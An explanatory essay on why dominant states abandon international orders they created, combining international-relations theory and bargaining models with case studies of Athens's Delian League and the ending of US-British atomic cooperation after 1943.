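# When the leading state rejects the international rules it built

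## Why a leading state is expected to defend its order, and when it would not

An international order is the rules, institutions and settled practices by which states deal with one another. Most orders are shaped more by one state than by any other. The United States did the most to found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the trade system that later became the World Trade Organization, and Britain had a comparable influence on finance and shipping in the nineteenth century. Scholars of international relations call such a state the leading state, the dominant power or the hegemon. Much of their work on how orders break down is about the challenger, a different state that grows strong under rules others wrote and then tries to change them.

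Leading states also reject their own rules. Athens did so in the fifth century BC, when it made its allies into subjects, and the United States has done so several times since 1945, both when it feared decline and when it had no rival. The question now arises for artificial intelligence too, because a state or company that pulled far enough ahead might no longer need arrangements it had accepted when it was weaker. The best-known theory of how power passes from one state to another does little to explain such cases, because it assumes that the leading state is content.

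### Organski's satisfied leader

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958) and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). He pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with the dominant power at the top, a few great powers below it, and the many middling and small states further down. As Rauch summarises the theory in *Beyond Peace and War* (2015), the dominant power designs the order to suit its interests and convictions, then defends it, partly by force and partly through international organisations in which it and its allies hold more than their share of the votes. The dominant power and its allies also receive most of the benefits. Other states may come to think the order is rigged, but the dominant power can ignore them while they stay weak.

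War becomes a danger when a discontented state grows strong enough to equal or overtake the dominant power. Organski did not expect such a state to attack while it was much weaker, because it would lose. Parity gives a challenger only the opportunity to fight. If it is satisfied with the order, it has no reason to do so, and power can change hands peacefully. Rauch complains that popular versions of the theory, in which rising powers always fight, leave out the role of satisfaction.

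Organski disagreed with the older balance-of-power school, which held that peace is safest when states are evenly matched. He thought it safest when one side is far ahead, because the stronger state "need not fight at all to get what it wants" and the weaker one would be foolish to fight.

In this account, the leading state can only make concessions to the challenger or refuse them; it has no grievance of its own. Organski and his followers treated it as satisfied by definition because it created the order and presides over it. That is a reasonable description of a state that has just won a great war and set the terms of the peace. Rauch objects that the theory treats this temporary satisfaction as permanent. Over a long period of dominance, an order can develop in ways its founder never intended, and the founder can acquire interests that the old rules do not serve.

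The assumption has also shaped how scholars collect evidence. *The United States and the Status Quo* (Barber 2017) found that many measures of satisfaction compare a state with the hegemon. Organski counted a state as dissatisfied if it had no alliance with the dominant power and had taken no part in creating the order. Later researchers compared portfolios of alliances: the more a state's allies overlap with the hegemon's, the more satisfied they take it to be. The hegemon always gets a perfect score on this measure because it is being compared with itself, so the measure cannot show that a leading state is dissatisfied. Barber proposed comparing the leading state with its own past conduct and with prevailing norms instead, which could show either satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

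Researchers have not settled how to measure dissatisfaction in any state. In *Roundtable XII-2*, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) debated a book by Steve Chan, one of the theory's most persistent critics. J. Patrick Rhamey defended the theory and faulted Chan for passing over recent work that supports it, but he conceded that researchers had not fully solved the measurement problem.

### Rank and rules

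Chan's main criticism in *Challenging the liberal order* (2021) was that scholars confuse the international order, meaning its rules and institutions, with the distribution of power among states. They then assign motives by definition, treating rising states as revisionist and established ones as defenders of the status quo. But a leading state can be happy to be first and unhappy with the rules. Chan held that a dominant state is not permanently committed to the rules it did most to foster, and that a rising state does not necessarily want to overthrow the order under which it has risen. He thought recent history supported this, since China had become less revisionist as its power grew, while the United States had become more revisionist, especially under Donald Trump. In his view, the main pressure on the liberal order came from domestic politics in the West. Yilmaz and Wang had argued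 in 2019 that the hegemon itself can be the dissatisfied party in a power transition. If they are right, a contented challenger is not enough to preserve peace or the existing rules.

The distribution of power can shift while the rules of the international order stay the same, as happened when the United States rose. It became the strongest state in the world by material measures long before it took charge of any international order, and Organski and Kugler themselves remarked that it kept its distance from Europe, then the centre of world politics.

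Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power*, use the same distinction to classify states by whether they accept the order and whether they accept the distribution of military power. A status-quo state accepts both, and a revolutionary state rejects both. A "positionalist" state accepts the rules but wants a larger share of power under them. A "reformist" state is content with the distribution of power but wants different rules. The term "reformist" is neutral, since such a state may want to destroy something valuable. They class the revisionist hegemon as reformist, and suspect that the United States under both George W. Bush and Trump was close to this type.

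The classification also includes a motive that Organski's pyramid leaves out. A hegemon generally wants to preserve a distribution of power that favours it. If it comes to believe that its own trade rules are helping a rival to grow, and it cares more about its rank than about the rules, it will attack the rules. Its aim is still to stay first, even though it appears to be turning against an order it created. Domestic changes can also turn a government against the rules, even when the state's standing abroad has not changed. An industry that the trading system hurts may gain political weight, or a new governing coalition may dislike the order on ideological grounds.

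In practice the two motives mix. Cooley and colleagues admit that no real state fits any of their types exactly, and that much of the hostility to the liberal order in Western countries is probably related to real or perceived shifts in global power. A government that accuses its partners of cheating may also worry that they are catching up.

A dissatisfied leading state does not always act. Rauch distinguishes satisfaction from "will to power", which covers how active a state is abroad, whether it has a project for the world and what means it is ready to use. Scholars of power transitions usually consider this will only in the challenger, if at all. A leading state with a grievance but little will may stop maintaining its order without trying to change it. It is therefore useful to call a state dissatisfied when it expects a greater net benefit from changing the present arrangements than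 from keeping them, and revisionist only when it acts to change them.

### When force would pay

The definition of a dissatisfied state can almost be written as a formula, and Powell (1996) provided the mathematics for the case of war in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*. In his model, two states bargain over how to divide something, such as territory. Powell notes that the same mathematics applies to a choice among international orders that distribute benefits differently. One state holds a share q and the other holds 1 − q. They take turns proposing a new division, and the state that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it and make a counteroffer, or attack.

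War ends with one side taking everything. The leading state wins with probability p, and fighting costs it c whether it wins or loses. On average, then, war brings it p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c, or p − c. What it has without fighting is q. It is dissatisfied when

p − c > q.

In words, p is the share it could expect to win by force, and force is attractive only if that share, less the cost of fighting, exceeds the share it already holds. (Powell compares p − c with the utility of q. For a state that is neutral towards risk this is q itself. A cautious state values a certain share somewhat more highly than an equal gamble, and so needs a bigger advantage before war tempts it.)

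Take a leader that holds 65 percent of the benefits, so that q = 0.65, and for which fighting costs 0.10. If its chance of winning is 0.70, force would bring it 0.60. That is less than it has, and it is satisfied. If its chance rises to 0.80, force would bring it 0.70, and it is dissatisfied. The turning point is 0.75. Add a challenger with the remaining 0.35 and the same cost of fighting, and the two states' positions are these:

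| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's return from force (it holds 0.65) | Challenger's return from force (it holds 0.35) | Dissatisfied state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Challenger |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Neither |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Neither |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Leader |

The top row shows Organski's challenger. The bottom row shows a state his theory does not account for, a leader so strong that its privileged share has become too small for its power. Between 0.55 and 0.75, both states prefer what they have. The width of that band depends on the losses that war would cause. If war caused no losses, the band would shrink to the single point where each state's share exactly matched its power.

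No row can show both states dissatisfied. If both were, then p − c₁ > q and (1 − p) − c₂ > 1 − q, where c₁ is the leader's cost of fighting and c₂ is the challenger's. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 − c₁ − c₂ > 1, which requires the total cost of fighting to be less than zero. The two states' chances of winning add up to one, and so do their shares, so war can only reduce the total, and the states cannot both gain from it. The proof needs both states to agree on p. If the leader puts its own chance of winning at 0.80 while the challenger thinks the odds are even, both will prefer to fight.

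A satisfied leader can become dissatisfied if its power grows, its cost of fighting falls, or its share of the benefits shrinks. In the example, the leader is content at p = 0.70 because it receives 0.65 of the benefits, while force would yield 0.60 after a fighting cost of 0.10. If that cost falls to 0.04, force yields 0.66, slightly more than the leader already has. If instead its share of the benefits slips to 0.55, force becomes the better choice even though it still yields only 0.60. This last change matches Rauch's order that drifts away from its founder. It also matches a suggestion that Barber draws from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry's account of the American trading system, which Ikenberry thought had begun to reproduce itself without much American leadership. If so, Barber observes, the United States may lose the outsized gains it once drew from running the system, and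 a widespread belief that this has happened produces the sense of grievance whether or not the belief is correct.

Powell's results also go against Organski's argument that an overwhelmingly strong state gets its way without fighting. Powell agreed that a weaker opponent is more likely to accept any given demand, but a stronger state demands more. In the model, the probability of war depends on the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits, and a very powerful state's share of the benefits can fall short of its share of power as easily as a rising state's can.

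A dissatisfied state can get what it wants without going to war. When each side knows how much the other would lose by fighting, the satisfied state offers just enough to make fighting pointless. The leader with p = 0.80 would receive an offer of 0.70 and take it, and the order would shift in its favour. War becomes possible when the satisfied state is unsure how much the other is willing to suffer. It can avoid war with a generous offer, but it often does best to risk a smaller one, which concedes less if accepted and leads to war if rejected.

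Powell acknowledged that the model has only two states, so nobody can form a coalition against the stronger one, and that it keeps the distribution of power fixed. The second limit matters a good deal for a leading state that breaks rules because it foresees its own decline. We can use the model to work out what such a state would prefer at its present strength and at its future strength, but not what it does today because it fears decline.

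### Leaving without a war

Most rule-breaking by leading states involves no fighting. A government stops honouring a promise, blocks an institution or withdraws from a treaty. Powell notes that earlier scholars, among them Robert Keohane, Joseph Nye and Stephen Krasner, had suggested that international regimes tend to fail when the benefits they confer no longer match the underlying distribution of power, even where nobody threatens force. The same kind of comparison between benefits and power can describe a leading state that breaks rules without fighting, as in the following illustration, which is not a published result.

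Let B stand for the benefits that the order brings to the leading state and L for the limits that it places on the leader's freedom. Let O be the leader's outside option, meaning what it could get by acting alone or through separate deals. Leaving has a price too: R for retaliation by others and T for lost trust, which makes later promises harder to sell. The leader leaves when

O − (R + T) > B − L.

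Suppose the order is worth 70 to the leading state and the limits it imposes reduce that by 10, so staying is worth 60. The state's outside option is worth 80, but retaliation and lost trust would reduce that by 25, so leaving is worth 55. The state stays, even though it could get more on its own than the order provides. If its lead grows until the outside option is worth 90, leaving is worth 65 and the state leaves. It would also have left if the losses from the limits had risen from 10 to 20, or if the expected losses from leaving had fallen from 25 to 15. Nobody can put these quantities on one scale in real cases, but the comparison shows which facts to look for.

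This condition differs from Powell's because his two states divide a fixed total, so at most one of them can want a change by force. Members of an order create value together, so it is possible for all of them to want to leave at once, or for none to. His finding about concessions also applies here. If the other members know that the leader is about to leave, and are able to concede enough to keep it, they will. Many threats to leave are probably requests for such concessions, and some departures happen because the other members misjudged how much they needed to concede.

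The outside option is the easiest of these quantities to overestimate. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) asked whether being the only great power frees a state from restraints. By their figures, the United States produced 27.5 percent of the world's output at current prices in 2006 and accounted for 46 percent of its military spending. But they insisted on distinguishing power as resources from power as influence, since a state may have every material advantage and still fail to get the results it wants. Influence is what matters in deciding whether to stay or leave. A leading state that expects to win every separate negotiation because it is the larger party will rate its outside option highly, and it may find out only after leaving that its partners had been cooperating for the sake of the rules.

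The consequences of leaving the order are also hard to predict. Other states may be slow to punish a leading state because they depend on it for markets or protection. Cooley and colleagues point out that America's allies did not build up armies against it after 2001, although several opposed its conduct. They were broadly content with the distribution of power and used diplomacy to defend the rules. A government that looked only for retaliation would have concluded that breaking rules did it almost no harm. But states that fear the leader will withdraw its services in trade, finance or security can find or build replacements, which Cooley and colleagues call goods substitution. After some years they need the leader less, often when the government that prompted the change has already left office.

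### Self-binding and its weak point

If the comparison is right, a leading state with a strong outside option should accept few limits. Yet the victors of several great wars accepted some. In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry tried to explain why, using the settlements after 1815, 1919, 1945 and the end of the Cold War. As Roland (2003) describes the book, a victor can seek a stable peace in three ways. It can rely on a balance of power, which keeps shifting. It can dominate, which works as long as it remains much stronger than other states. Or it can build something like a constitution. Stable orders of this kind have, in Ikenberry's phrase, "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". The strongest state gains less from its strength, and a state that loses a dispute need not fear losing everything.

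A state that has just won a great war is at or near its peak, and it knows that its advantage will fade. If it used that advantage to take as much as possible now, weaker states would resist where they could and desert it once it declined. Instead it offers to limit its own power by accepting rules, votes and consultation, and in return the weaker states agree to an arrangement that suits it. According to *The Problem of Order*, the opening chapter of *After Victory*, this restraint calms fears that the strong state will dominate the others or abandon them. In this exchange, which political scientists call self-binding, the leader gives up short-term gains for an order that continues to favour it when it can no longer impose one.

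Whether the trade is worth making depends on how far ahead the leading state looks. Suppose, with invented figures, that restraint makes it lose 10 a year during twenty years of strength and gain an extra 15 a year during the following twenty years of decline. In total, it gains 300 and loses 200. But a government that discounts the future at more than about 2 percent a year will value the later gains below the earlier losses and refuse. Statesmen who have just come through a world war may well be patient enough to accept. It is less clear that a government facing an election in two years would be, and the bargain also depends on every later government keeping it.

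The standing objection to Ikenberry is that such bonds hold only while the leader wants them to. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that binding institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a hegemon's power. No court or police force can make the leading state keep its promises. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which an agreement that would benefit everyone fails because one party will later have both the reason and the ability to break it. Powell (2004), citing his own earlier work and James Fearon's, notes that a rapid shift in military power can lead to war when states cannot commit to agreements. By the same reasoning, weaker states in an order should trust the leader's promises least when they expect it to grow much stronger.

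Ikenberry argues that the greater the leading state's advantage after a war, the greater its capacity to lock in a favourable order, because it has more restraint to offer other states. This creates a difficulty for his argument, because the same advantage makes the restraint less believable when a state strong enough to write the rules is also the hardest to hold to them.

Ikenberry's answer, which is good up to a point, is that institutions become harder to leave as they accumulate. Each agreement connects with others, firms and ministries arrange their business around them, and leaving one disrupts the rest. He also thinks that democracies can bind themselves more credibly, because their decisions are open and many people have to agree before policy changes. In terms of the comparison above, self-binding raises R and T. The leading state then loses more by leaving, which will hold it back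 if its outside option is only a little better than the order. But self-binding does not lower the outside option itself. If that option improves faster than the losses from leaving grow, self-binding fails, and it fails sooner if a government that places no value on trust comes to power. Ikenberry himself described the Bush administration's strategy as that of a revisionist state trying to turn a temporary advantage in power into a world order that it would run. The institutions had not prevented the attempt, though one can argue that they increased the losses it brought.

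### Four ways to revise an order from the top

Besides staying in an order or leaving it, a leading state can often keep the order's benefits and drop its limits. It can do this in four ways, each with its own drawback.

Exemption means that the leading state keeps a rule for others but excuses itself. After 2001, the United States claimed a right to strike first against threats that had not yet fully developed, but did not extend that right to other states generally. The political scientist Robert Jervis attributed this largely to the absence of any rival able to check the United States. Exemption is attractive because the rule still restrains other states, but it lasts only as long as they tolerate it, and each use gives them a precedent for doing the same.

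A leader that chooses conversion keeps the institution but uses it for a different purpose. Athens led an alliance of Greek cities against Persia and came to use the alliance's money and ships to rule its members. Conversion can bring the leader more than the original bargain did. It works only if members cannot leave, since they now contribute to a purpose they never agreed to.

Hollowing out means that the leader stays in an institution but stops it from working. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization until too few remained to hear a case. The leader keeps its seat and escapes rulings it dislikes. Because it never formally leaves, hollowing out is easy to miss in statistics. *Contesting Revisionism* (Chan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) sets standards for revisionism that include policy statements and participation in institutions,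 according to a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva. A count of memberships alone would still record the state as a member in good standing.

Exit, finally, is formal departure from an agreement or organisation. Barber cites the American withdrawal in 2017 from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries that the United States had signed but not ratified. Exit removes the limits on the leader completely, but the leader also loses its vote and its influence over what the other members do next. Exit also shows whether the others can manage without the leader, which a leader can keep uncertain by only threatening to leave.

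## Athens turns the Delian League into an empire

In 480 and 479 BC an alliance of Greek cities under Spartan leadership drove back a Persian invasion. Many cities on the Aegean islands and coasts wanted to carry on the war, but they had come to hate the Spartan commander, Pausanias. In 478/7 (the Athenian year ran from summer to summer) they turned to Athens. Modern historians call the new alliance the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where it kept its money. Within about thirty years Athens ruled most of the members as subjects. The political scientist Stephen Walt uses this as an example of "predatory hegemony", in which a leading state exploits its partners.

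The main source is Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914, in Richard Crawley's translation). Thucydides, an Athenian general exiled by his city during its long war with Sparta, covers the league's first decades briefly to explain how Athenian power grew. Decrees and accounts that the Athenians carved on stone fill some of the gaps. *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire* (Lambert, 2017) translates and discusses two of the most important.

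### Ships for money

When the league was founded, according to Thucydides (1.96–97), the Athenians decided which cities would contribute ships and which money. The declared aim was to take revenge on the Persian king by ravaging his territory. Athenian officials, the Treasurers for Hellas, received the money, which the Greeks called *phoros* and English historians call tribute. The members were independent and acted on the resolutions of a common congress, which met in the temple on Delos. Athens therefore commanded the alliance and controlled its money from the start, although the allies could vote and some had their own fleets.

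The allied fleets limited Athens more than the votes did, because a leader that needs its partners' ships has to keep the partners willing. Thucydides (1.99) explains how this limit disappeared. Campaigns took men away from home, and the Athenians strictly enforced service on people who were not used to it, so most allies asked to pay money instead of sending ships. Athens used the money to expand its own navy, while the allies stopped building warships and training crews. Allies that later revolted lacked the equipment and experience to fight. By 431, as Lambert notes, only the islands of Chios and Lesbos still supplied ships.

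Thucydides thought the allies were to blame for their own weakness, because they chose to pay Athens instead of supplying ships. But the choice made sense for each city on its own, since a few ships from a small island hardly affected the balance of power with Athens, and paying was easier than serving. It was dangerous because so many cities made it. Each time a city switched to paying, the allies became less able to retaliate if Athens broke its promises, and their payments funded the fleet that Athens would use against them.

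### Naxos, Thasos and the move to Athens

The island of Naxos tried to leave the League in the 470s or soon after. The Athenians besieged it and forced it back in, which Thucydides (1.98) calls the first time they broke the original agreement by subjugating an allied city. Athens had some justification, because Persia still had a fleet and a city that left would have been protected from it at the other members' expense. Thucydides also says that most revolts began when allies fell behind in supplying money or ships, or failed to serve.

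That defence became weaker after the Athenians and their allies destroyed a Phoenician fleet of 200 ships in Persian service at the battle of the Eurymedon in the early 460s. It hardly applies to Thasos, which revolted in 465 after quarrelling with Athens over trading posts and a mine on the mainland opposite the island (1.100). The quarrel had nothing to do with Persia. The Athenians beat the Thasians at sea and besieged them until 463, then made them pull down their walls, hand over their ships and give up the mine.

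Historians usually place the treasury's move from Delos to Athens in 454 BC. From 454/3 the Athenians carved yearly lists of the one-sixtieth of the tribute they set aside for the goddess Athena. Plutarch, a biographer writing some five centuries later, reports that they justified the move by citing the danger from Persia. The fighting with Persia stopped around 450, whether or not the two sides signed a treaty, but the Athenians kept collecting tribute. Thucydides does not say when the league's common congress last met.

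In 446 the cities of Euboea, a large and fertile island next to Athenian territory, revolted and lost. An inscription preserves the oaths that Athens and one of these cities, Chalkis, probably exchanged afterwards. Lambert compares them with the oath in an earlier Athenian settlement with Erythrai, in Asia Minor, whose councillors swore loyalty to the Athenians and the allies. The men of Chalkis swore loyalty to Athens alone. They promised not to revolt, to pay whatever tribute they could persuade the Athenians to accept, and to obey the Athenian people. Anyone who refused the oath lost his citizenship and his property.

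Athens made promises to Chalkis too. Its councillors and jurors swore not to expel the city's people, destroy the city, or punish anyone without trial. But each promise lapsed if Chalkis disobeyed, and the Athenian Assembly could authorise punishment without trial whenever it chose. The promises bound Athens very weakly, since Athens also decided when they no longer applied.

### What the allies paid

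The Greeks counted large sums in talents of 6,000 drachmas each. A drachma was about a day's wage for a skilled labourer, so the first assessment of 460 talents equalled about 2.8 million days of skilled work. The table gives the main figures for the total tribute, all of which are open to doubt.

| Date | Talents a year | What the figure measures | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 478/7 | 460 | First assessment (Thucydides 1.96) | The later historian Diodorus gives 560 |
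| 454/3–432/1 | About 350–400 | Payments, calculated from Athena's sixtieth (Lambert) | Only parts of the lists survive |
| 431 | About 600 | Average tribute (Thucydides 2.13) | The lists imply much less |
| 425/4 | 1,460–1,499 | New assessment (Lambert) | The stone is damaged, and 960–999 is also possible |

Lambert suggests that Thucydides counted what Athens demanded, while the lists record what it received. Either way, the burden on an average city in 431 was probably not much heavier than in 478. The total had risen mainly because more cities belonged to the league and more of them paid in money. Over the first half-century, then, the conversion to empire changed who controlled the money and what it was for, but had little effect on the rate.

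Tribute was only part of what Athens took. It confiscated land in several allied territories and gave it to Athenian settlers, and wealthy Athenians came to own large estates there. One of them, Oionias, held land and unharvested crops on Euboea worth more than 81 talents when the state confiscated his property after a scandal in 415. Chalkis paid 3 talents in tribute in 442/1. This compares the value of property with a yearly payment, but it suggests how much the tribute figures leave out.

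Athens raised the tribute during the Peloponnesian War, which began in 431 BC. At the outset Pericles, the leading Athenian politician, told the citizens to keep firm control of the allies, because their payments were the source of Athenian strength (Thucydides 2.13). Athens still had 6,000 talents in reserve, but it spent heavily. In 425/4 Thoudippos carried a decree for a new assessment, on the ground that the tribute had become too little. The decree, published in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League, 425/4 BC*, allowed no city to pay less than before unless its land was too poor. Chalkis went from 3 talents to 10, and Eretria, its neighbour on Euboea, from 3 to 15.

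Lambert prefers the higher reading of the damaged total because most of the surviving entries are at least three times the pre-war payments. Athens was unlikely to collect all of it. The assessors listed more than 400 cities, about twice as many as are known to have paid in any one year, and they assessed the island of Melos at 15 talents although it had never joined the league. Still, the Athenian politician Andocides claimed in 391 that receipts had exceeded 1,200 talents after the peace of 421, so Athens may have collected most of the increase.

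### The dispute over the decrees

Whether Athens tightened its rule from strength or under pressure depends partly on the dates of its decrees, but few of the inscribed stones have a readable date. For much of the twentieth century, scholars relied on the shape of the letter sigma. Athenian masons first cut it with three strokes and later with four, and most specialists believed that the older form died out around the middle of the fifth century. They therefore dated several stern decrees with three-stroke sigmas to the 450s and 440s.

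Harold Mattingly argued from 1961 onwards that many of these decrees belonged to the 420s. The dispute came to centre on a treaty between Athens and Egesta, a city in Sicily. Its text had three-stroke sigmas and named the official after whom the year was called, but the name was damaged. Most scholars read it as Habron, who held office in 458/7, while Mattingly read Antiphon, who held it in 418/7. Vickers (1996) reported that physical evidence published by Mortimer Chambers and colleagues seemed to confirm Mattingly's reading. If that reading is right, masons were still using the three-stroke sigma decades after it had supposedly disappeared. Lambert now treats the rule as an error.

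Without the rule, scholars have to date each decree by its contents. Kleinias' decree, for example, required cities to send a sealed record with their tribute to prevent theft on the way, and sent four Athenians to demand arrears. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree about tribute of Delian League ("Kleinias' decree")* dates it to 425/4 or a little later, because the decree mentions the cow and suit of armour that each city had to bring to an Athenian festival, a duty that Thoudippos had only just extended to all the cities he reassessed.

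Mattingly also wanted to move the Chalkis oaths to 424/3. Lambert considers the question open but thinks 446 is more likely, because the terms match Thucydides's account of that year, when Athens reached an agreement with most of Euboea but expelled the people of one city, Hestiaia.

The strict rules on collection are now dated to the 420s, when Athens was paying for a war, rather than to the 440s, when they would have looked like the work of a state with nothing to fear. In the summer of 425 alone, Athens had forces in Sicily, on the Spartan coast and outside Corinth. Lambert attributes the reassessment more to the cost of these campaigns than to any new desire to dominate, and he points out that most of the threats in Thoudippos' decree targeted Athenian officials who might be slow. However, the redating does not affect Naxos, Thasos or the move of the treasury, which all came well before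 the war.

### Advantage, fear and benefit

Thucydides (3.10–11) presents the allies' side in a speech he attributes to envoys from Mytilene, the chief city of Lesbos, which revolted in 428. They said they had joined the league to free the Greeks from Persia, not to help Athens subjugate them. The allies had failed to stop Athens, they said, because too many of them had votes to agree on a common defence. Athens had led the stronger allies against the weaker ones first, which left the strong without allies when their turn came. It could also cite Mytilene's votes as proof that free cities supported its campaigns. By this account, the league's institutions helped Athens turn it into an empire, because they divided the members and made coercion look like a common decision.

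The envoys were asking Sparta for help, so they had good reason to make Athens look bad. But their account agrees with Thucydides' own statement that the Athenians came to find it easy to subdue any ally that tried to leave. It supports the view that Athens stopped seeking its allies' consent once it no longer needed it. Naxos is a difficulty for this view, because Athens used force there early, before the allies can have replaced many of their ships with payments of money. Athens seems to have been strong enough from the beginning to subdue a single island, and to have gained the same advantage over the rest as they disarmed.

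Pericles gave a different reason for keeping the empire. In 430, during a plague and soon after a Spartan-led army had ravaged the countryside for the second time, he told the Athenians that their empire was like a tyranny: "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is unsafe" (Thucydides 2.63). Cities that Athens had coerced might take revenge once they were free. In Thucydides' debate at Melos, set in 416, Athenian envoys likewise say that they fear a rising by their own subjects more than defeat by a rival power such as Sparta (5.91, trans. Charles Forster Smith, 1919). This fear was probably sincere, although Pericles was trying to talk a weary audience out of making peace. It explains why Athens would not relax its control better than it explains why Athens had tightened it, since the Athenians had created most of the danger themselves.

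Many allies may also have kept benefiting from the league. Athens tended to support democracies, and ordinary citizens in some cities had reason to prefer Athens to their own oligarchs, who looked to Sparta. The Athenian politician Cleon, arguing for harsh punishment of Mytilene, said that the city had been independent and highly honoured, so its revolt was aggression (Thucydides 3.39). Athenian protection was also valuable, since Persia reclaimed Greek cities in Asia Minor once Athens weakened. But it is hard to tell how many allies were content, because cities that stayed in the league out of fear would have paid their tribute and kept quiet, just as willing members would.

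Of these explanations, growing advantage best accounts for the years before 431. In those years Athens took over the treasury and kept collecting tribute after the Persian war had ended, and no emergency forced it to do either. Fear and the need for money explain more of what Athens did in the 420s. The benefits to the allies help explain how one city could hold so many others for so long.

### The revolts after Sicily

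Athens lost a fleet and an army in Sicily in 413. The same year, the Spartans built a fort at Dekeleia, north of Athens, which cut the overland supply route from Euboea. Two years later a Peloponnesian fleet defeated the Athenians off Eretria. Some of the survivors fled into the city, thinking it friendly, and the Eretrians killed them. Lambert, following book eight of Thucydides's history, writes that all of Euboea then revolted except Hestiaia, which Athenian settlers had occupied since 446. The news alarmed the Athenians more than the disaster in Sicily had, because Euboea had become more valuable to them than their own countryside.

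Athens now needed the goodwill of its allies, which it had stopped cultivating. Each city that revolted stopped paying tribute, leaving Athens with less money to put down the revolts. When Athens lost its last fleet in 405, almost all the remaining allies immediately deserted it. The main exception was Samos, where democrats who owed much to Athenian support held out. Athens surrendered in 404, and Sparta dissolved the empire.

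Other Greek cities still distrusted Athens after its empire fell. When the Athenians invited cities into a new league in 377 BC, they had to promise in writing that members would pay no tribute and receive no garrison, and that no Athenian would own land in members' territory.

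## The United States ends atomic cooperation with Britain, 1943–1948

The United States made its atomic agreement with Britain in 1943, before it had a bomb or could be sure of getting one. By August 1945 it was the only state with one, and by January 1948 it had stopped most of the exchange of information and persuaded Britain to give up its veto over the bomb's use. Athens already commanded the Delian League when it began to rule the other members, whereas the American advantage came from a new technology and grew quickly. This makes the American case more similar to a possible lead in AI.

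### What the two countries promised

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Britain began the first project to design a bomb in 1941 and pressed the Americans to take the idea seriously. The American Manhattan Project started in 1942 and soon outgrew the British effort. Cooperation then faltered, and in February 1943 Winston Churchill reminded President Roosevelt's assistant Harry Hopkins about reciprocity and asked for cooperation to resume, according to the State Department's *List of papers* on that year's conferences.

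Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms of atomic cooperation at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement*, each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent", and not to tell third parties about the project unless both agreed. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, lists the remaining terms. The two countries would exchange research fully, and a Combined Policy Committee would approve, case by case, exchanges about the design and running of large plants. Britain also let the American president set the terms on which it could profit from atomic energy after the war.

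Roosevelt and Churchill reasoned, sensibly, that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. But their decision put the factories, and the knowledge of how to run them, in the United States. As with the Greek cities that paid Athens instead of building ships, the division of labour widened the gap between the partners. Britain relied on a promise to protect its interests after the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders approved an aide-mémoire (a written record of a conversation) which provided that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it.

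The Quebec consent clause was applied once, when Britain consented to the atomic bombing of Japan before the United States carried it out in August 1945. An editorial note in the State Department records cites the clause as the reason Washington needed Britain's consent.

### The exchange stops

On 15 August 1945, as the war ended, President Truman directed his departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to prevent the release of atomic information, according to State Department records. Three months later, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

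They soon disagreed about what the phrase meant. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and now deserved information that would speed up its new programme. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it obliged the United States to help Britain build a plant for making plutonium, the other bomb material. Mackenzie King declined to take a strong position on the question despite Attlee's urging, as the State Department (1946) correspondence shows.

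The Quebec terms gave Truman's reading some support, since they had never promised unrestricted exchange of information about large plants. But according to Arneson, the Americans' own draft of a new agreement had provided for exchanging whatever information each country's programme required. The Americans had second thoughts when Britain announced that it would build large plutonium reactors on British soil, which they considered exposed to attack.

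American negotiators also objected that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties. Publishing a three-country atomic pact might have damaged the talks on international control. In April 1946 Britain proposed recording the arrangement in the committee's minutes instead, but the Americans answered that they would still have to report it. Yet in 1948 they got around this difficulty by recording a new arrangement in secret minutes of the same committee.

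The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, ended most of the remaining cooperation. It transferred the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Section 10 required the Commission to control "Restricted Data", meaning information on atomic weapons, the materials for them and the use of those materials to produce power. It also prohibited exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act made no exception for Britain, and in January 1947 the five commissioners told a British diplomat, Roger Makins, that it forbade them to continue the wartime partnership.

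### Congress learns of the British veto

Congress had passed the Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. Hewlett and Duncan, the Commission's official historians, found in *Atomic Shield* (1969) that three senators central to atomic policy, Arthur Vandenberg, Tom Connally and Bourke Hickenlooper, still did not know about the consent clause in March 1947. Truman did not fully understand the agreements. Yet a British member of Parliament had disclosed some details of the Quebec terms in the House of Commons in October 1945, as he recalled in a later debate (Hansard, 1951), where he complained that Britain had handed over "a great national asset".

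The Act required the Commission to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fully informed. The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, had been asking the State Department since December 1946 to disclose the agreements. On 5 May 1947 the committee learned that half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain. A week later Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the committee about the consent clause. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were shocked and angry, and urged the administration to demand Britain's share of the ore in return for financial aid.

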